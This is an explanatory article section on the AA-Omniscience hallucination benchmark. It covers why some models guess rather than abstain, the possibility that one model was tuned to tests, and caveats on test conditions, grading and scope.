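Model size doesn't determine the hallucination rate either. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but weren't always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that doesn't reason, beat the larger Kimi K2 models on net score because its hallucination rate was only 51%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* adds that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because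 they guessed so often.

In these early results, capable models guessed more than weaker ones, but in the 2026 results some of the most capable models guessed much less. Highly capable models can evidently guess either often or rarely. On version 1, the best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September, while developers were also improving their models' reasoning.

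### Why Argon guesses so little

None of this explains why Argon is cautious. Google may have rewarded abstention in training, as TruthRL did, or changed the training data or the model's standing instructions. Developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell. A single released model with strong reasoning and a low hallucination rate is enough to refute the claim that the two can't go together, but comparing released models doesn't measure how much a given amount of reasoning raises or lowers the rate.

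Google could also have tuned the model to tests like this one. Bloomberg reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that two people thought Argon might suffer from "benchmaxxing", in which engineers raise test scores at the expense of the product. They weren't talking about AA-Omniscience in particular, but Argon might still guess more when users don't tell it, as the test does, that it may admit ignorance.

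The testing conditions also complicate comparisons. Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and other models at 0, so the two groups differ in temperature as well as reasoning. Each model gets only one attempt at each question. The Claude entries are labeled "Default Fallback", and an earlier entry for Claude Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as its fallback, so a second model may have written some of their answers.

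One company designs the questions, runs the test and publishes the ranking. In version 1.1, an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the answers. Some of the questions are public, though, so outsiders can repeat part of the test. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

The test doesn't allow web search, which many users can turn on. Search would supply many of the missing facts, so the differences between models might shrink. Artificial Analysis argues that knowledge still matters because a model has to know what to search for. In its example, someone asks about MCP in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, and a model that doesn't know the term searches for "Multi Client Persistence".

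The test also covers only short answers. A model that declines obscure questions may still write long answers that cite sources that don't support its claims, a failure HalluHard measures. Even on short answers, the overall ranking may not hold for a particular subject. At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science, so a hospital choosing a model then would have had reason to consider one other than the overall leader.
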